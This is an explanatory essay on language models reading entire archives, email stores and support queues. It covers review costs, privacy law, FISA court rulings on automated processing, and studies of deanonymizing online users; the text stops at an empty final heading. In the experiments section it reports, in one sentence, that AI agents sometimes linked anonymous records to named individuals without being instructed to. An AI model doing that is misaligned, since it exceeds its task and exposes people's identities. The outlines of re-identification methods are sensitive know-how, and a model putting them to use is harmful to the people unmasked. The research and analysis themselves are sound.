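# Reading at scale: what changes when a model can cheaply read every document in an archive, email store or support queue

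## How a model reads an archive and what that costs

Reading at scale means having a language model process every document in a collection, where people could read only a sample or the results of a search. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to respond to written requests with text. Governments, companies and courts have long kept more documents than they could afford to read, and email and cheap storage left them with even more. A model can do a first reading for cents a document, sometimes for a fraction of a cent.

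Most of the public figures on that price come from lawsuits in the United States. In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. Someone has to decide which documents are responsive, meaning that they fall within what the other side has asked for. *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes large cases in which dozens to hundreds of contract lawyers label millions of documents, all working from the same written instructions.

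The three kinds of collection that matter here are message stores, archives and support queues. A message store, which lawsuits draw on, might hold a company's email or the calls and texts that an intelligence agency has gathered. The employer or agency controls the copies, but people wrote the messages for one another, and often about others who never sent one. An archive, such as a county's property deeds or a ministry's old case files, usually sits with a public body. Its authors are often officials, many of them dead, and the people it describes had little say over what went in. In a support queue, customers write to a firm, mostly about themselves, and expect someone there to read it. The queue also contains the staff's replies. In all three, whoever holds the copies can run a model over them, even if other people wrote them.

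### From files to flags

First, someone copies the files out of mail servers, phones, shared drives or boxes and removes duplicates, so that an email in forty inboxes counts once. Character-recognition software then converts scanned pages to text, and transcription software does the same for recorded speech, though many current models can read an image of a page directly. A name garbled at this point stays garbled in every later step. Omrani and colleagues excluded image files and other material unsuited to language analysis, which gave them a test collection of about 134,000 documents.

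A model accepts a limited amount of text in one request, so long documents have to be split. The operator cuts a 300-page contract into sections, usually with some overlap, and records which sections belong together. A clause on page 280 may depend on a definition on page 4, and the model can misread the clause if it doesn't see the definition in the same request.

The operator writes one instruction and sends it to the model with each document in turn, saving each answer. Omrani and colleagues adapted their instruction from the guidance that senior lawyers had written for the human team. They kept the description of responsiveness, the important names and terms, and the list of sub-topics. They cut the passages on lawyer–client confidentiality and on blacking out personal details, because surplus guidance that a person can ignore was likely to make the model do worse. The model had to quote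 any passages that might make the document responsive, give reasons for and against, and then choose a score of 1 (not responsive), 2 (borderline), 3 (responsive) or 4 (very responsive). Two further codes covered errors and documents with too little information to judge.

Operators do not usually trust a first draft of the instruction. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), set out the routine in legal work: lawyers label a small set of documents without seeing the model's answers, compare the two sets of labels, reword the instruction and run it again until the agreement is close enough. (Several of these researchers, like several behind *Beyond the Bar*, work for Relativity, a company that sells review software.)

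The answers go into a database alongside the documents. They may be labels, as in a lawsuit, or facts. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracted data on concrete from 278 scientific publications. The operator can then sort and count the answers, and someone must choose a cutoff. Omrani and colleagues treated every score of 2 or more as responsive. A cutoff of 3 would have sent fewer documents forward but would probably have missed some responsive ones.

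So far the model has read each document separately, so it cannot detect when one email contradicts another, a limit that Omrani and colleagues acknowledge in their own system. To get an overview of the whole collection, the operator counts the labels, or has a model summarise the saved notes in batches and then summarise those summaries. This second pass costs little because notes are much shorter than documents, but it cannot recover details that the first pass left out of the notes.

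Finally, a law firm passes the flagged items to a lawyer. A support desk may also pass them to a person, or it may let the label trigger an action directly, such as sending the complaint to another department, paying a refund or closing the case. The reading software can be the same either way.

### Search and exhaustive reading

Lawyers have used keyword search to thin out electronic files since the 1980s. It returns only documents that contain the chosen words, so it misses relevant ones that are worded differently. Ahmadia and colleagues recount an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, in which experienced legal staff searched a real collection that they knew well. The staff believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20 per cent.

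Retrieval by similarity of meaning partly overcomes the limits of keyword search. The software converts every passage and the searcher's question into long lists of numbers, so that text with similar meanings gets similar lists. It then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A search for "bribe" can turn up a memo about a "facilitation fee". But the searcher still has to think of bribery, and still reads only the top-ranked results.

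Before language models arrived, lawyers were already using software to score whole collections. From about 2005 they used technology-assisted review, in which software learns from documents that people have labelled and then scores the rest. Each new case needed its own large set of labelled examples, and the software could not explain its scores. A language model can start from a written instruction alone, and it answers in words.

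Having a model read every document and describe it in words can also reveal things nobody asked about. Suppose a firm has a model describe, in one phrase, the problem in each of last month's 50,000 support messages, and then groups the phrases. If 300 customers report that a charger gets hot, that group appears in the results even if nobody suspected the charger. A keyword search would find those messages only if somebody thought to search for "charger". The instructions must allow the model to report such findings. If it may only score documents from 1 to 4 for relevance to one lawsuit, it will give an email about an unrelated fraud a 1 without mentioning the fraud.

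### Four measures

Suppose a model reads 1,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant, and produces this result:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the collection that is relevant, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. Lawyers call it richness or prevalence. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, here 90 of 135, or 67 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents that the review flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent.

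The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. A model can wrongly flag only 5 per cent of irrelevant documents even though a third of the documents it flags are irrelevant. The same model will have lower precision in a collection where relevant documents are rarer. High recall proves little by itself, since a model that flags every document has 100 per cent recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a review with 95 per cent recall and 10 per cent precision, which returns nine irrelevant documents for every relevant one.

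In real work, no one knows in advance which documents are relevant, so experts label a random sample and treat those labels, called the reference coding, as correct. Recall is therefore an estimate, and its margin of error depends largely on how many relevant documents the sample contains.

### The cost of a million documents

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word or a punctuation mark, and they charge more for tokens that the model writes than for tokens that it reads. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) reports on a search of property deeds in Santa Clara County, California, for covenants that barred people from homes because of their race. One deed page and its instruction came to 922 tokens. At the price of an older OpenAI model, $1 per million tokens, all 5.2 million pages would have cost about $4,794, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The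 publications on concrete used far more tokens, about 257,000 of input and 52,000 of output each, which suggests that the pipeline put the same text through the model many times. At December 2025 prices for GPT-4o, that came to $1.17 a publication, compared with an estimated $7.20 for extraction by hand.

The most useful recent cost figures for the mixed documents of a lawsuit come from DecoverAI, a company that sells review software. In June 2026 it ran nine models on the same 100 documents and measured the tokens each one used. According to ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy*, the cost ranged from $0.0012 to $0.0813 per document, and the most expensive model ranked second to last in accuracy. At those rates, one million documents would cost $1,200 to $81,300.

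This range is rough. DecoverAI published neither the documents nor the token counts, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the calculation. A collection of longer documents would cost more. The estimate uses June 2026 prices. Providers revise their prices often, so anyone planning a review would need to recalculate from the current list.

People review about 40 documents an hour, according to two estimates that both come from the lawyer Robert Keeling. He gave that as the usual rate in a talk recorded in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*, when he was head of electronic discovery at the law firm Sidley Austin. He later ran a comparison at another firm, Redgrave, where a 24-person team spent about 1,123 hours reviewing some 45,000 documents (45,004, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*). Keeling's *Results Are In* (2026) reports the
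comparison. The team's rate was also about 40 an hour if they read every document, but it may have been lower because they used software that puts likely documents first and often lets reviewers stop early. The estimate of 40 falls within the range Nicholas Cole describes in an account for the law firm Foley & Lardner. A team expected to review 50 to 60 documents an hour was managing fewer than 30, then exceeded 60 after the project manager grouped the documents by topic.

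ComplexDiscovery surveyed 53 people in the trade in the winter of 2025–26 for *The Pricing Pulse* (2026). The most common hourly rate they gave for lawyers who review documents was $25 to $40 for remote work and more than $40 for on-site work. Clients pay these rates, and the reviewers presumably earn less.

A person reading 40 documents an hour would need 25,000 hours to read a million. At $25 to $40 an hour, that would cost $625,000 to $1,000,000, or about 63 cents to $1 a document. This is in line with the survey respondents who quoted a price per document, who most often said 50 cents to $1. Keeling's 24 people, working full-time, would need about half a year. A model reading two documents a second, the speed Keeling gave in the talk, would need just under six days.

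On these figures, the model is between eight and eight hundred times cheaper. Few law firms save that much, because most buy the reading from a vendor. A companion article on AI-assisted review in ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) series reports that the most common charges are 11 to 50 cents a document, although more than a third of respondents could not name a figure.

| Way of reading one million documents | Cost |
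|---|---|
| Model, metered fees at June 2026 prices | $1,200 to $81,300 |
| Model, at vendors' most common charges | $110,000 to $500,000 |
| People, 40 documents an hour at $25 to $40 | $625,000 to $1,000,000 |

An organisation with its own engineers can get close to the cost in the first row. A client who rents the service pays the price in the second row, and at the top of that range may save little compared with using human readers.

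The cost of having people read a whole archive was often only theoretical. Santa Clara County holds 84 million pages of deeds. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* estimates that reviewing them manually at 60 pages an hour would take 1.4 million staff hours, or about 160 years for one person working around the clock, and would cost $22.4 million at California's minimum wage.

### What the token bill leaves out

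Before a model can read documents, someone has to collect, convert and store them. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* gives $250 to $350 an hour as the standard rate for forensic collection, the careful copying of data for use as evidence. Ahmadia and colleagues cite one case in which storage during the review cost almost $430,000. They also cite a 2012 survey by the RAND Institute for Civil Justice, which found that 73 per cent of the cost of producing electronic documents went on review, 19 per cent on processing and 8 per cent on collection. The survey's figures are old, but if they still held, 27 per cent of the cost would remain even if review were free.

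After the model has read the archive, people still have to check its results and follow up on the documents it flags. The model-based review in Keeling's comparison took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, compared with 1,123, but that model also flagged more documents for people to look at. At the rate in the 1,000-document table, a million documents would produce 135,000 flagged items. Lawyers reading all of them at 40 an hour would need 3,375 hours, at a cost of roughly $84,000 to $135,000, which is more than the most expensive model in DecoverAI's test would cost to read the whole million. Documents that the software cannot process often go back to people as well, at ordinary rates. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes a review for confidential legal advice that cost 75 per cent less than the estimate for having people read everything, a large saving but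 well short of 99 per cent.

These other costs have already limited what a model gets to read. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over the agreed files and gave the model only the files that matched. The plaintiffs wanted the model to read all of them. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Baker McKenzie's *United States Early Court Approval for AI Document Review* (2026) attributes the refusal to the burden of processing, hosting and validating so much raw data. According to Holland & Knight (2026), prosecutors sometimes insist that the model go first and that search terms be applied only afterwards.

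## The view that the cost of reading protected people

Santa Clara County did not read its deeds because reading them cost too much. The same cost kept police, employers and strangers from reading most of what other people write. On one view, much of everyday privacy depended on that cost, and people lose that privacy when reading becomes cheap.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard, makes this case in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023). He uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance, which shows where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, from spying, which uses a hidden microphone to record what they said. Phones, payment cards and websites made surveillance cheap because they record movements and purchases as part of their normal operation. Spying stayed expensive because an agency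 that tapped a thousand phones still needed people to listen to the calls and make sense of them.

A language model can do the listeners' work, such as reducing an hour-long meeting to a page or sorting millions of conversations by topic. It also lets an agency that has stored everything search the past conversations of people it had no reason to suspect at the time. The agency could ask who discussed a certain subject last month, or who plans to attend a protest. It could map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then finding everyone those people passed the instructions to.

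In January 2026 Schneier published *AI and Spying*, a longer version of his 2023 essay with footnotes. In 2023 he had written that the need for human labour always limited "spying", which he changed to "mass spying" in the new version. The new claim is easier to defend, since governments have long found people to listen to the few they most wanted to hear. Schneier cites the legal scholar Gregory Brazeal, who in 2020 discussed the high cost of labour as a historical limit on the state. Neither version gives figures for what listening used to cost or how much of it agencies left undone.

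### Practical obscurity and structural rights

American law uses the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that lawfully available information has because it is hard to find or assemble. The term comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI held "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS reporter and a press-freedom group asked for the sheet on Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had linked to organised crime. They argued that releasing it would barely reduce Medico's privacy, because each arrest or conviction was already on public record somewhere.

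The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". If the items had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for them. The Court held that rap sheets on private citizens are exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

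The decision supports this view less than its language suggests. The Court was interpreting one exemption in one statute, and it noted in a footnote that whether the Constitution protects the same interest is a separate question. The ruling also kept outsiders from getting the compilation but did not stop the FBI from compiling it. The opinion cites *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), in which the Court let New York keep a central computer file of everyone who had obtained certain drugs on prescription, although it acknowledged the threat to privacy. People who use a model to read an archive or a mail server usually already hold the copies, as the FBI did.

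Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) supplied a more general theory. One standard legal account holds that a person has a right to be left alone in some respect when the law forbids others to interfere. Surden pointed out that prices, social norms and physical obstacles also stop people from interfering. Some obstacles are deliberate, such as a fence. Others, which Surden calls latent structural constraints, are by-products of the technology of the day. For example, anyone could have read a social security number in a paper court file, but only by visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the files and searching thousands of pages. That effort put off nearly everyone, so legislators had little reason to forbid the search.

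Surden argues that people have something like a right when society relies on such an obstacle, instead of a law, to protect them. In one respect it is stronger than a legal right, because people can break a law and face the penalty afterwards, whereas a large enough obstacle prevents the act. But the obstacle can disappear without a vote. When courts put searchable records online, it had much the same effect as repealing a privacy law. Surden calls this a rights-shift.

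*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific publishing, where journals hide authors' names from the reviewers who judge their papers. Reviewers could always have tried to work out who wrote a paper, but few would have gone to much trouble to do so, and a language model now lets them try with little effort.

### What it cost to follow a car

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. The Supreme Court's majority ruled against them because they had trespassed on the car. Justice Samuel Alito wrote a separate opinion, joined by three colleagues, that relied on the cost of surveillance. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant surveillance would have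 taken a large team and several vehicles, so police would have attempted it only in an unusually important case.

Alito gave no cost figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, counting an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and leaving out the price of equipment.

| Method of tracking a suspect for 28 days | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
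| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

Tracking someone with a beeper still takes two agents in a car around the clock. Tracking them with a GPS device takes two agents for two hours, to fit and remove it, and a $40 subscription. After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI said it had about 3,000 such devices in use. Following that many people covertly on foot or by car would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed.

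Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for courts that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. GPS tracking easily meets that threshold, but beeper tracking does not. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Because the rule compares each technique with the generation before it, a series of fivefold drops in cost would also never trigger it, however far the cost fell in total.

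Their figures cover the cost of collecting locations but not of reviewing the data afterwards, and they left communications to later work. The same test can be applied to reading, though. An agent who costs $50 an hour and reads 40 documents an hour, the usual rate for legal reviewers, costs $1.25 a document. The models in DecoverAI's test were roughly 15 to 1,000 times cheaper, so by this measure even the most expensive of them would count as a rights-shift. An agency that bought the reading from a vendor at 50 cents a document would get it only 2.5 times cheaper, well below the threshold.

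### How harmless pieces add up

Aggregation combines separate facts, each harmless or widely shared, to reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Suppose a country has 60 million people and an anonymous writer mentions being a nurse. If one person in 100 is a nurse, 600,000 candidates remain. A remark about a local bridge places the writer in a town where one person in 1,000 lives, which leaves 600. A complaint about working on their birthday, with the date, leaves one or two. This assumes that the clues are independent, but nurses might cluster in that town. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex are together enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans.

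The three remarks might be in different threads, years apart, among thousands of others about football. To connect them, a person would have to read everything and remember it, while a model can note the clues in each message and compare the notes at the end.

Two leaders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made this argument in early 2026, during a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, warned in a statement of 26 February that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He noted that the US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told a court that tools like Claude allow "aggregation and analysis of massive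 datasets at unprecedented scale". He gave the example of a government combining millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population, though each camera films a place where nobody expects privacy. Both men know the technology well, but Kaplan was giving evidence for one side of a lawsuit, and neither passage reports a test of these claims.

### Experiments on ordinary text

Researchers have run such tests since at least 2023, when Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer personal details from online posts. *SPARC* (2026) reports that they used 520 real Reddit profiles, labelled by hand with eight attributes. The models did not need to have memorised the posts in training. Staab and colleagues kept the profiles private because of what they contained, and much later work has used invented people instead, which makes the task easier. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points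 out that many tests use clean text written to contain the clues, while real activity is noisy and often unrelated to the trait in question.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of inferring personal details from people's posts. Its own system reads each post separately, records the people, places and habits mentioned, links them in a network and then queries the network about one trait at a time. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this system got 86.7 per cent of 700 details right for 269 invented people, including income, occupation and place of birth. Staab's simpler method, which gives the model a person's whole posting history at once, got 88.7 per cent.

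The harder trial used 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users, after the researchers had filtered out direct statements of the answers. They could check only age and sex. GraphProfiler was right 84.6 per cent of the time and Staab's method 92.1 per cent, although Staab's method failed on seven people whose histories were too long for the model. These scores make both methods look slightly better than they are, because a random guess gets sex right half the time and an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

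Khan and colleagues also traced each answer back to the comments behind it. In the median case, GraphProfiler cited about 3 per cent of a person's comments. Given only those comments, a model recovered the trait 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for the same number of comments chosen at random. A few comments contained much of the revealing information, but nobody could have identified them without reading the rest.

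Finding a nurse's name is more intrusive than inferring the nurse's age. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could name the people behind online accounts. To be able to check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67 per cent recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90 per cent precision). In the remaining cases it mostly declined to answer.

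Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours. Even two hours at the FBI's $50 an hour would cost 25 to 100 times as much as one attempt by the model. They stress that the model used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the difference was the price.

They then ran a larger matching test without web search, in which their system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Software first shortlisted the 100 accounts with the most similar content, and models then picked one and rated their confidence in the match. When the researchers set the system to answer only if its confidence was high enough for 99 per cent of its answers to be right, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. Adding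 more accounts to the pool made people only somewhat harder to find. With 90 per cent of answers right, the share of accounts found fell from 68 per cent in a pool of 1,000 to 55 per cent in a pool of 89,000.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for people who post under pseudonyms, but their results support a narrower claim. The researchers acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their CV are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, at 90 per cent precision, the system found only 3.1 per cent of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, compared with 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. This suggests that people who write little, or about little, still have some protection, and much more than people with years of posts.

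Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to named individuals without being instructed to. They also revisited an earlier case in which researchers had identified Netflix customers from film ratings that the company released without names. With the sparsest data, agents identified 79.2 per cent, against 56.0 per cent for the older kind of matching. The gap is much smaller than in Lermen's tests, presumably because ordinary software could always handle ratings in neat tables, while prose used to need a human reader.

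### Encryption, labour and accident

Encryption, one of Surden's examples of a deliberate barrier, can replace only part of the lost protection. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices unscramble a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it or have a model summarise it. That limits the future that Schneier describes. But encryption does not protect text that the reader holds legitimately, such as an employer's email, a support queue or a county archive, or public posts and data that a government has bought. People also leave traces outside their messages. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf models can infer private traits just from the advertisements a platform has shown someone.

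People who must publish can have a model rewrite their text to remove identifying clues, but it is uncertain how well this works. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations tested such defences only against models working alone, without web search, which Lermen's system used to put names to accounts.

A second reason for doubt is that even if labour no longer limits what a state can learn about people, it still limits what the state can do to them. Police still have to investigate and prosecutors still have to prepare a case, and there are only so many of them. A model that reads a million documents can easily flag more of them than most offices could follow up.

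This is a good objection to the idea that everyone will soon be under investigation, but it is weaker against the claim that cost used to protect ordinary people. Agencies once had to choose a suspect before they could afford to listen, and they assigned skilled investigators to the most valuable targets. Cheap reading lets an agency search everyone's messages first and choose suspects afterwards, so the same number of officers can investigate people they would never have heard of. Some uses need hardly any officers. A company can adjust its advertising automatically, and a fraudster can have a model write a scam to fit each victim. Schneier adds that people who know they are being watched conform and censor themselves whether or not anyone acts. The 2026 version supports this with a university's online article, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

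The hardest objection is that nobody promised people this protection. Police happened to lack the staff to read everything, and people who were once too expensive to catch do not obviously have a right to stay that way. In an earlier tracking case, *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court declined to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is welcome, but a sudden, radical gain in police power upsets a balance the Constitution was meant to preserve.

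Surden replies that when a cost reliably prevents something, legislators have no need to forbid it, so their silence doesn't show that they approved. They may never have thought about it. This is a reason to reconsider whether to forbid it, and perhaps to treat a new law as continuing an old protection, but it doesn't settle the question. Surden says explicitly that whether the court-file example involves a real privacy interest is a matter of policy.

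Surden also concedes that costs are a crude form of regulation, because they stop good conduct along with bad. The expense of reading records made it hard to find a stranger's social security number, but also hard to find the racial covenants in Santa Clara County's deeds. A law that made all reading expensive again would make both hard to find again. Surden therefore recommends a principle of "least constraint", which means forbidding the particular acts that are known to be harmful and allowing the rest. Applying it to reading at scale requires deciding whether the harmful act is the model's reading of a private message or what somebody later does with the result.

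## The view that a machine's reading harms no one until a person sees the result

Several American judges and legal scholars hold that software can go through every message in a store without intruding on or harming anyone, and that the intrusion starts only when a person sees something the software found.

In December 2005, the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency was intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Days later, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the *Washington Post* that machines cannot invade privacy by themselves, and that a first sift by computer keeps most private messages from ever reaching an intelligence officer. Most people's email providers already use software to check every incoming message for spam and viruses, and few users would say that someone at the company had read their mail.

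Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, has put this idea in more exact legal terms. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 student note in the *Texas Law Review*, summarises his argument. Kerr reads the Supreme Court's decisions as saying that a search takes place only when information is "exposed to human observation". He therefore argues that a judge should look at the whole chain, from the query through the scan of the database to the output, and ask what the output revealed. But Kerr built his theory for simpler software and leaves out queries run by artificial intelligence, such as a language model, because nobody can see how such a system reached its result.

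The note does make that claim. It proposes "human observability" as the first test for any automated system, meaning whether the system, by its own action, makes private information observable to anyone outside it. Under this test, a system that does so should get closer legal scrutiny, but one that only prepares data for a search a person may run later need not.

Matthew Tokson started from much the same premise in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011) and used it to defend users. Under the third-party doctrine, people who share information with someone else, such as a bank, generally lose their constitutional protection for it, and email users share all their messages with their provider's servers. Tokson argued that sharing with a server does not count, because a loss of privacy means exposure to "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". He concluded that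 users whose email passes only through machines keep their protection against the police.

The view is harder to reject than it first appears, because if a machine's reading counts as reading, then everyone with a spam filter has already shown their email to a third party. That would give the government a better argument for taking the email without a warrant.

### Why the word "query" matters

The secretive Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had to turn this idea into rules. It supervises Section 702, the US law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including their exchanges with Americans, without individual warrants. The law lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under the court's earlier approvals. The court reviews agencies' procedures for choosing targets, deleting or masking information about Americans that they don't need, and searching what they keep.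 It does not approve each target individually.

The rules on searching apply to a "query", which the statute defines as using one or more terms to retrieve collected communications. Before running one, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad and record a justification based on facts. An NSA analyst whose search term identifies an American also needs prior approval from the agency's lawyers. These requirements do not apply to operations that are not queries, so it matters a great deal what a machine can do to a message before the operation counts as a query.

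### The 2023 ruling on processing

In 2023 the NSA asked the court to approve a new definition of "processing". The definition covers whatever is necessary to make collected data intelligible and "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". An action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if, without any person looking, it produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. The NSA then excluded processing from its definition of a query, although Congress had put no such exclusion in the statute.

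The court approved the change on 11 April 2023. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, it began with the statutory definition of a query and treated everything from the search term to the retrieved message as a single act. On that reading, labelling is not a query because it retrieves nothing. The court then considered Congress's aim, which was to prevent unreasonable intrusion on Americans' privacy. It concluded that this concern arises only when information about an American reaches someone or is used, so labelling a message does not raise it.

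The court went further than Posner's argument. It acknowledged that Congress had concentrated on human inspection, but warned that software analysing private messages could put Americans at a serious disadvantage even if no person ever looked at the messages. It gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list with no human involvement. The court therefore kept automated use within the query rules, whether a person or an algorithm does the inspecting. Otherwise, an agency could have avoided the rules by using software instead of an analyst.

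Under the 2023 rules, a machine may convert, sort, index and label every message the NSA receives, including Americans' messages, and nobody has to give a reason for processing any particular one. *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, presents this as routine preparation that is often necessary before an analyst can run a query. A machine may also select data. The court examined a classified NSA system that automatically draws smaller datasets from the main pool, and found that the system ran no queries. Analysts still had to query the smaller datasets, which were less likely to contain information about Americans.

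The court devoted about fifteen pages of its opinion to the statutory question and about two to the constitutional one. It weighed the government's strong interest in foreign intelligence against an intrusion it considered smaller than that of human review, and suggested that processing might even protect privacy. It did not explain why a machine's review intrudes less. The *Texas Law Review* note is an attempt to do so.

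The definition is also looser than the word "processing" suggests, because it restricts what may be done with a label but not what the label may record. An older system might have marked a message as Arabic or as containing a phone number, but a language model could mark it as written by someone who is ill, in debt or angry with an employer. On a literal reading, a machine that makes such an inference and only stores it is still processing, because the second exception applies only if the machine both produces information and uses it.

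### The 2024 ruling on the CIA's tool

A year later the court considered a classified CIA system that mines and processes Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. To use the results of this processing, an analyst must switch the feature on when submitting a query, and the system then returns only information related to the query's terms. The case opened on 5 March 2024 and closed on 4 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. ODNI (2024) says that the tool makes processing more efficient "in a manner that does not involve a query", and that the court found its likely use consistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

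This ruling extended the first one. The CIA's procedures, unlike the NSA's, contain no exemption for processing, so the court could not rely on wording the agency had drafted for the purpose. It applied the ordinary definition of a query and reached the same answer, because the tool retrieves nothing until an analyst submits a query that meets the rules. Any agency with a similar tool could now make the same argument.

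The public does not know what software either agency runs. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* suggests that the CIA's tool probably resembles a search engine with a language model inside it, which would index each message by meaning on arrival so that an analyst could search for it later. The note bases this on how commercial search engines work, leaked and redacted documents, and press reports of agencies buying language models. The guess is plausible, but the NSA's definition dates from early 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, and the agency may well have written it with older tools in mind.

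At both agencies, the analyst must give reasons for a query before running it and seeing any results. The note concludes that a person must therefore run every query, since current AI systems probably could not state a factual reason for a search without first looking at the protected messages. This seems too confident, because an AI agent with access to an ordinary case file could cite facts from it, as an analyst does. The court has not publicly decided whether it would accept a model's reasons.

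### Following one label

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, estimated that by 2011 the government was collecting almost 250 million emails a year from internet companies under Section 702. Reading them all at the legal reviewers' rate of 40 an hour would take more than 3,000 people working full-time. A model could read them for between $300,000 and $20 million at the prices in DecoverAI's test.

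Suppose a model labels each of those emails by topic on arrival, and one of the labels is "organising a protest". A student in Ohio writes to her cousin in Lagos, who is a surveillance target: "Bring the banners on Saturday, and tell the others." The model gives her email that label. Months later, an analyst studying unrest in Nigeria asks for all emails with the label from the month she wrote and receives 400, including hers.

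In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states called a query about an American "a Fourth Amendment event" that must be reasonable in its own right, even if the agency collected the data lawfully. The court worried that querying such a vast store begins to resemble a general warrant. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge held in 2025 that the government had needed a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The surveillance court disagrees, judging the programme as a whole rather than requiring a separate constitutional inquiry for each query.

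| Account | The model labels 250 million emails | The analyst retrieves 400 of them | Software acts on the label and nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner | No intrusion | Intrusion, once someone reads them | No intrusion on privacy |
| Kerr, for ordinary software | No search | A search, judged by what the output reveals | No search without exposure to a person |
| Human observability | No intrusion | Intrusion | Intrusion, if the effect is observable |
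| Surveillance court | Processing | A query, which needs a prior justification | Outside the exemption, so treated as a query |
| *Hasbajrami* appeals court | Not decided | A separate event, which must be reasonable | Not decided |

Under every account in the table, the labelling is not an intrusion, so nothing has yet happened to the writers of the other 249,999,600 emails. Under Surden's theory of structural rights, the loss would come earlier. The student's email does not contain the word "protest", so a keyword search for it would have missed her. The label removed that obstacle to finding her before the analyst had asked for anything.

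### When software acts alone

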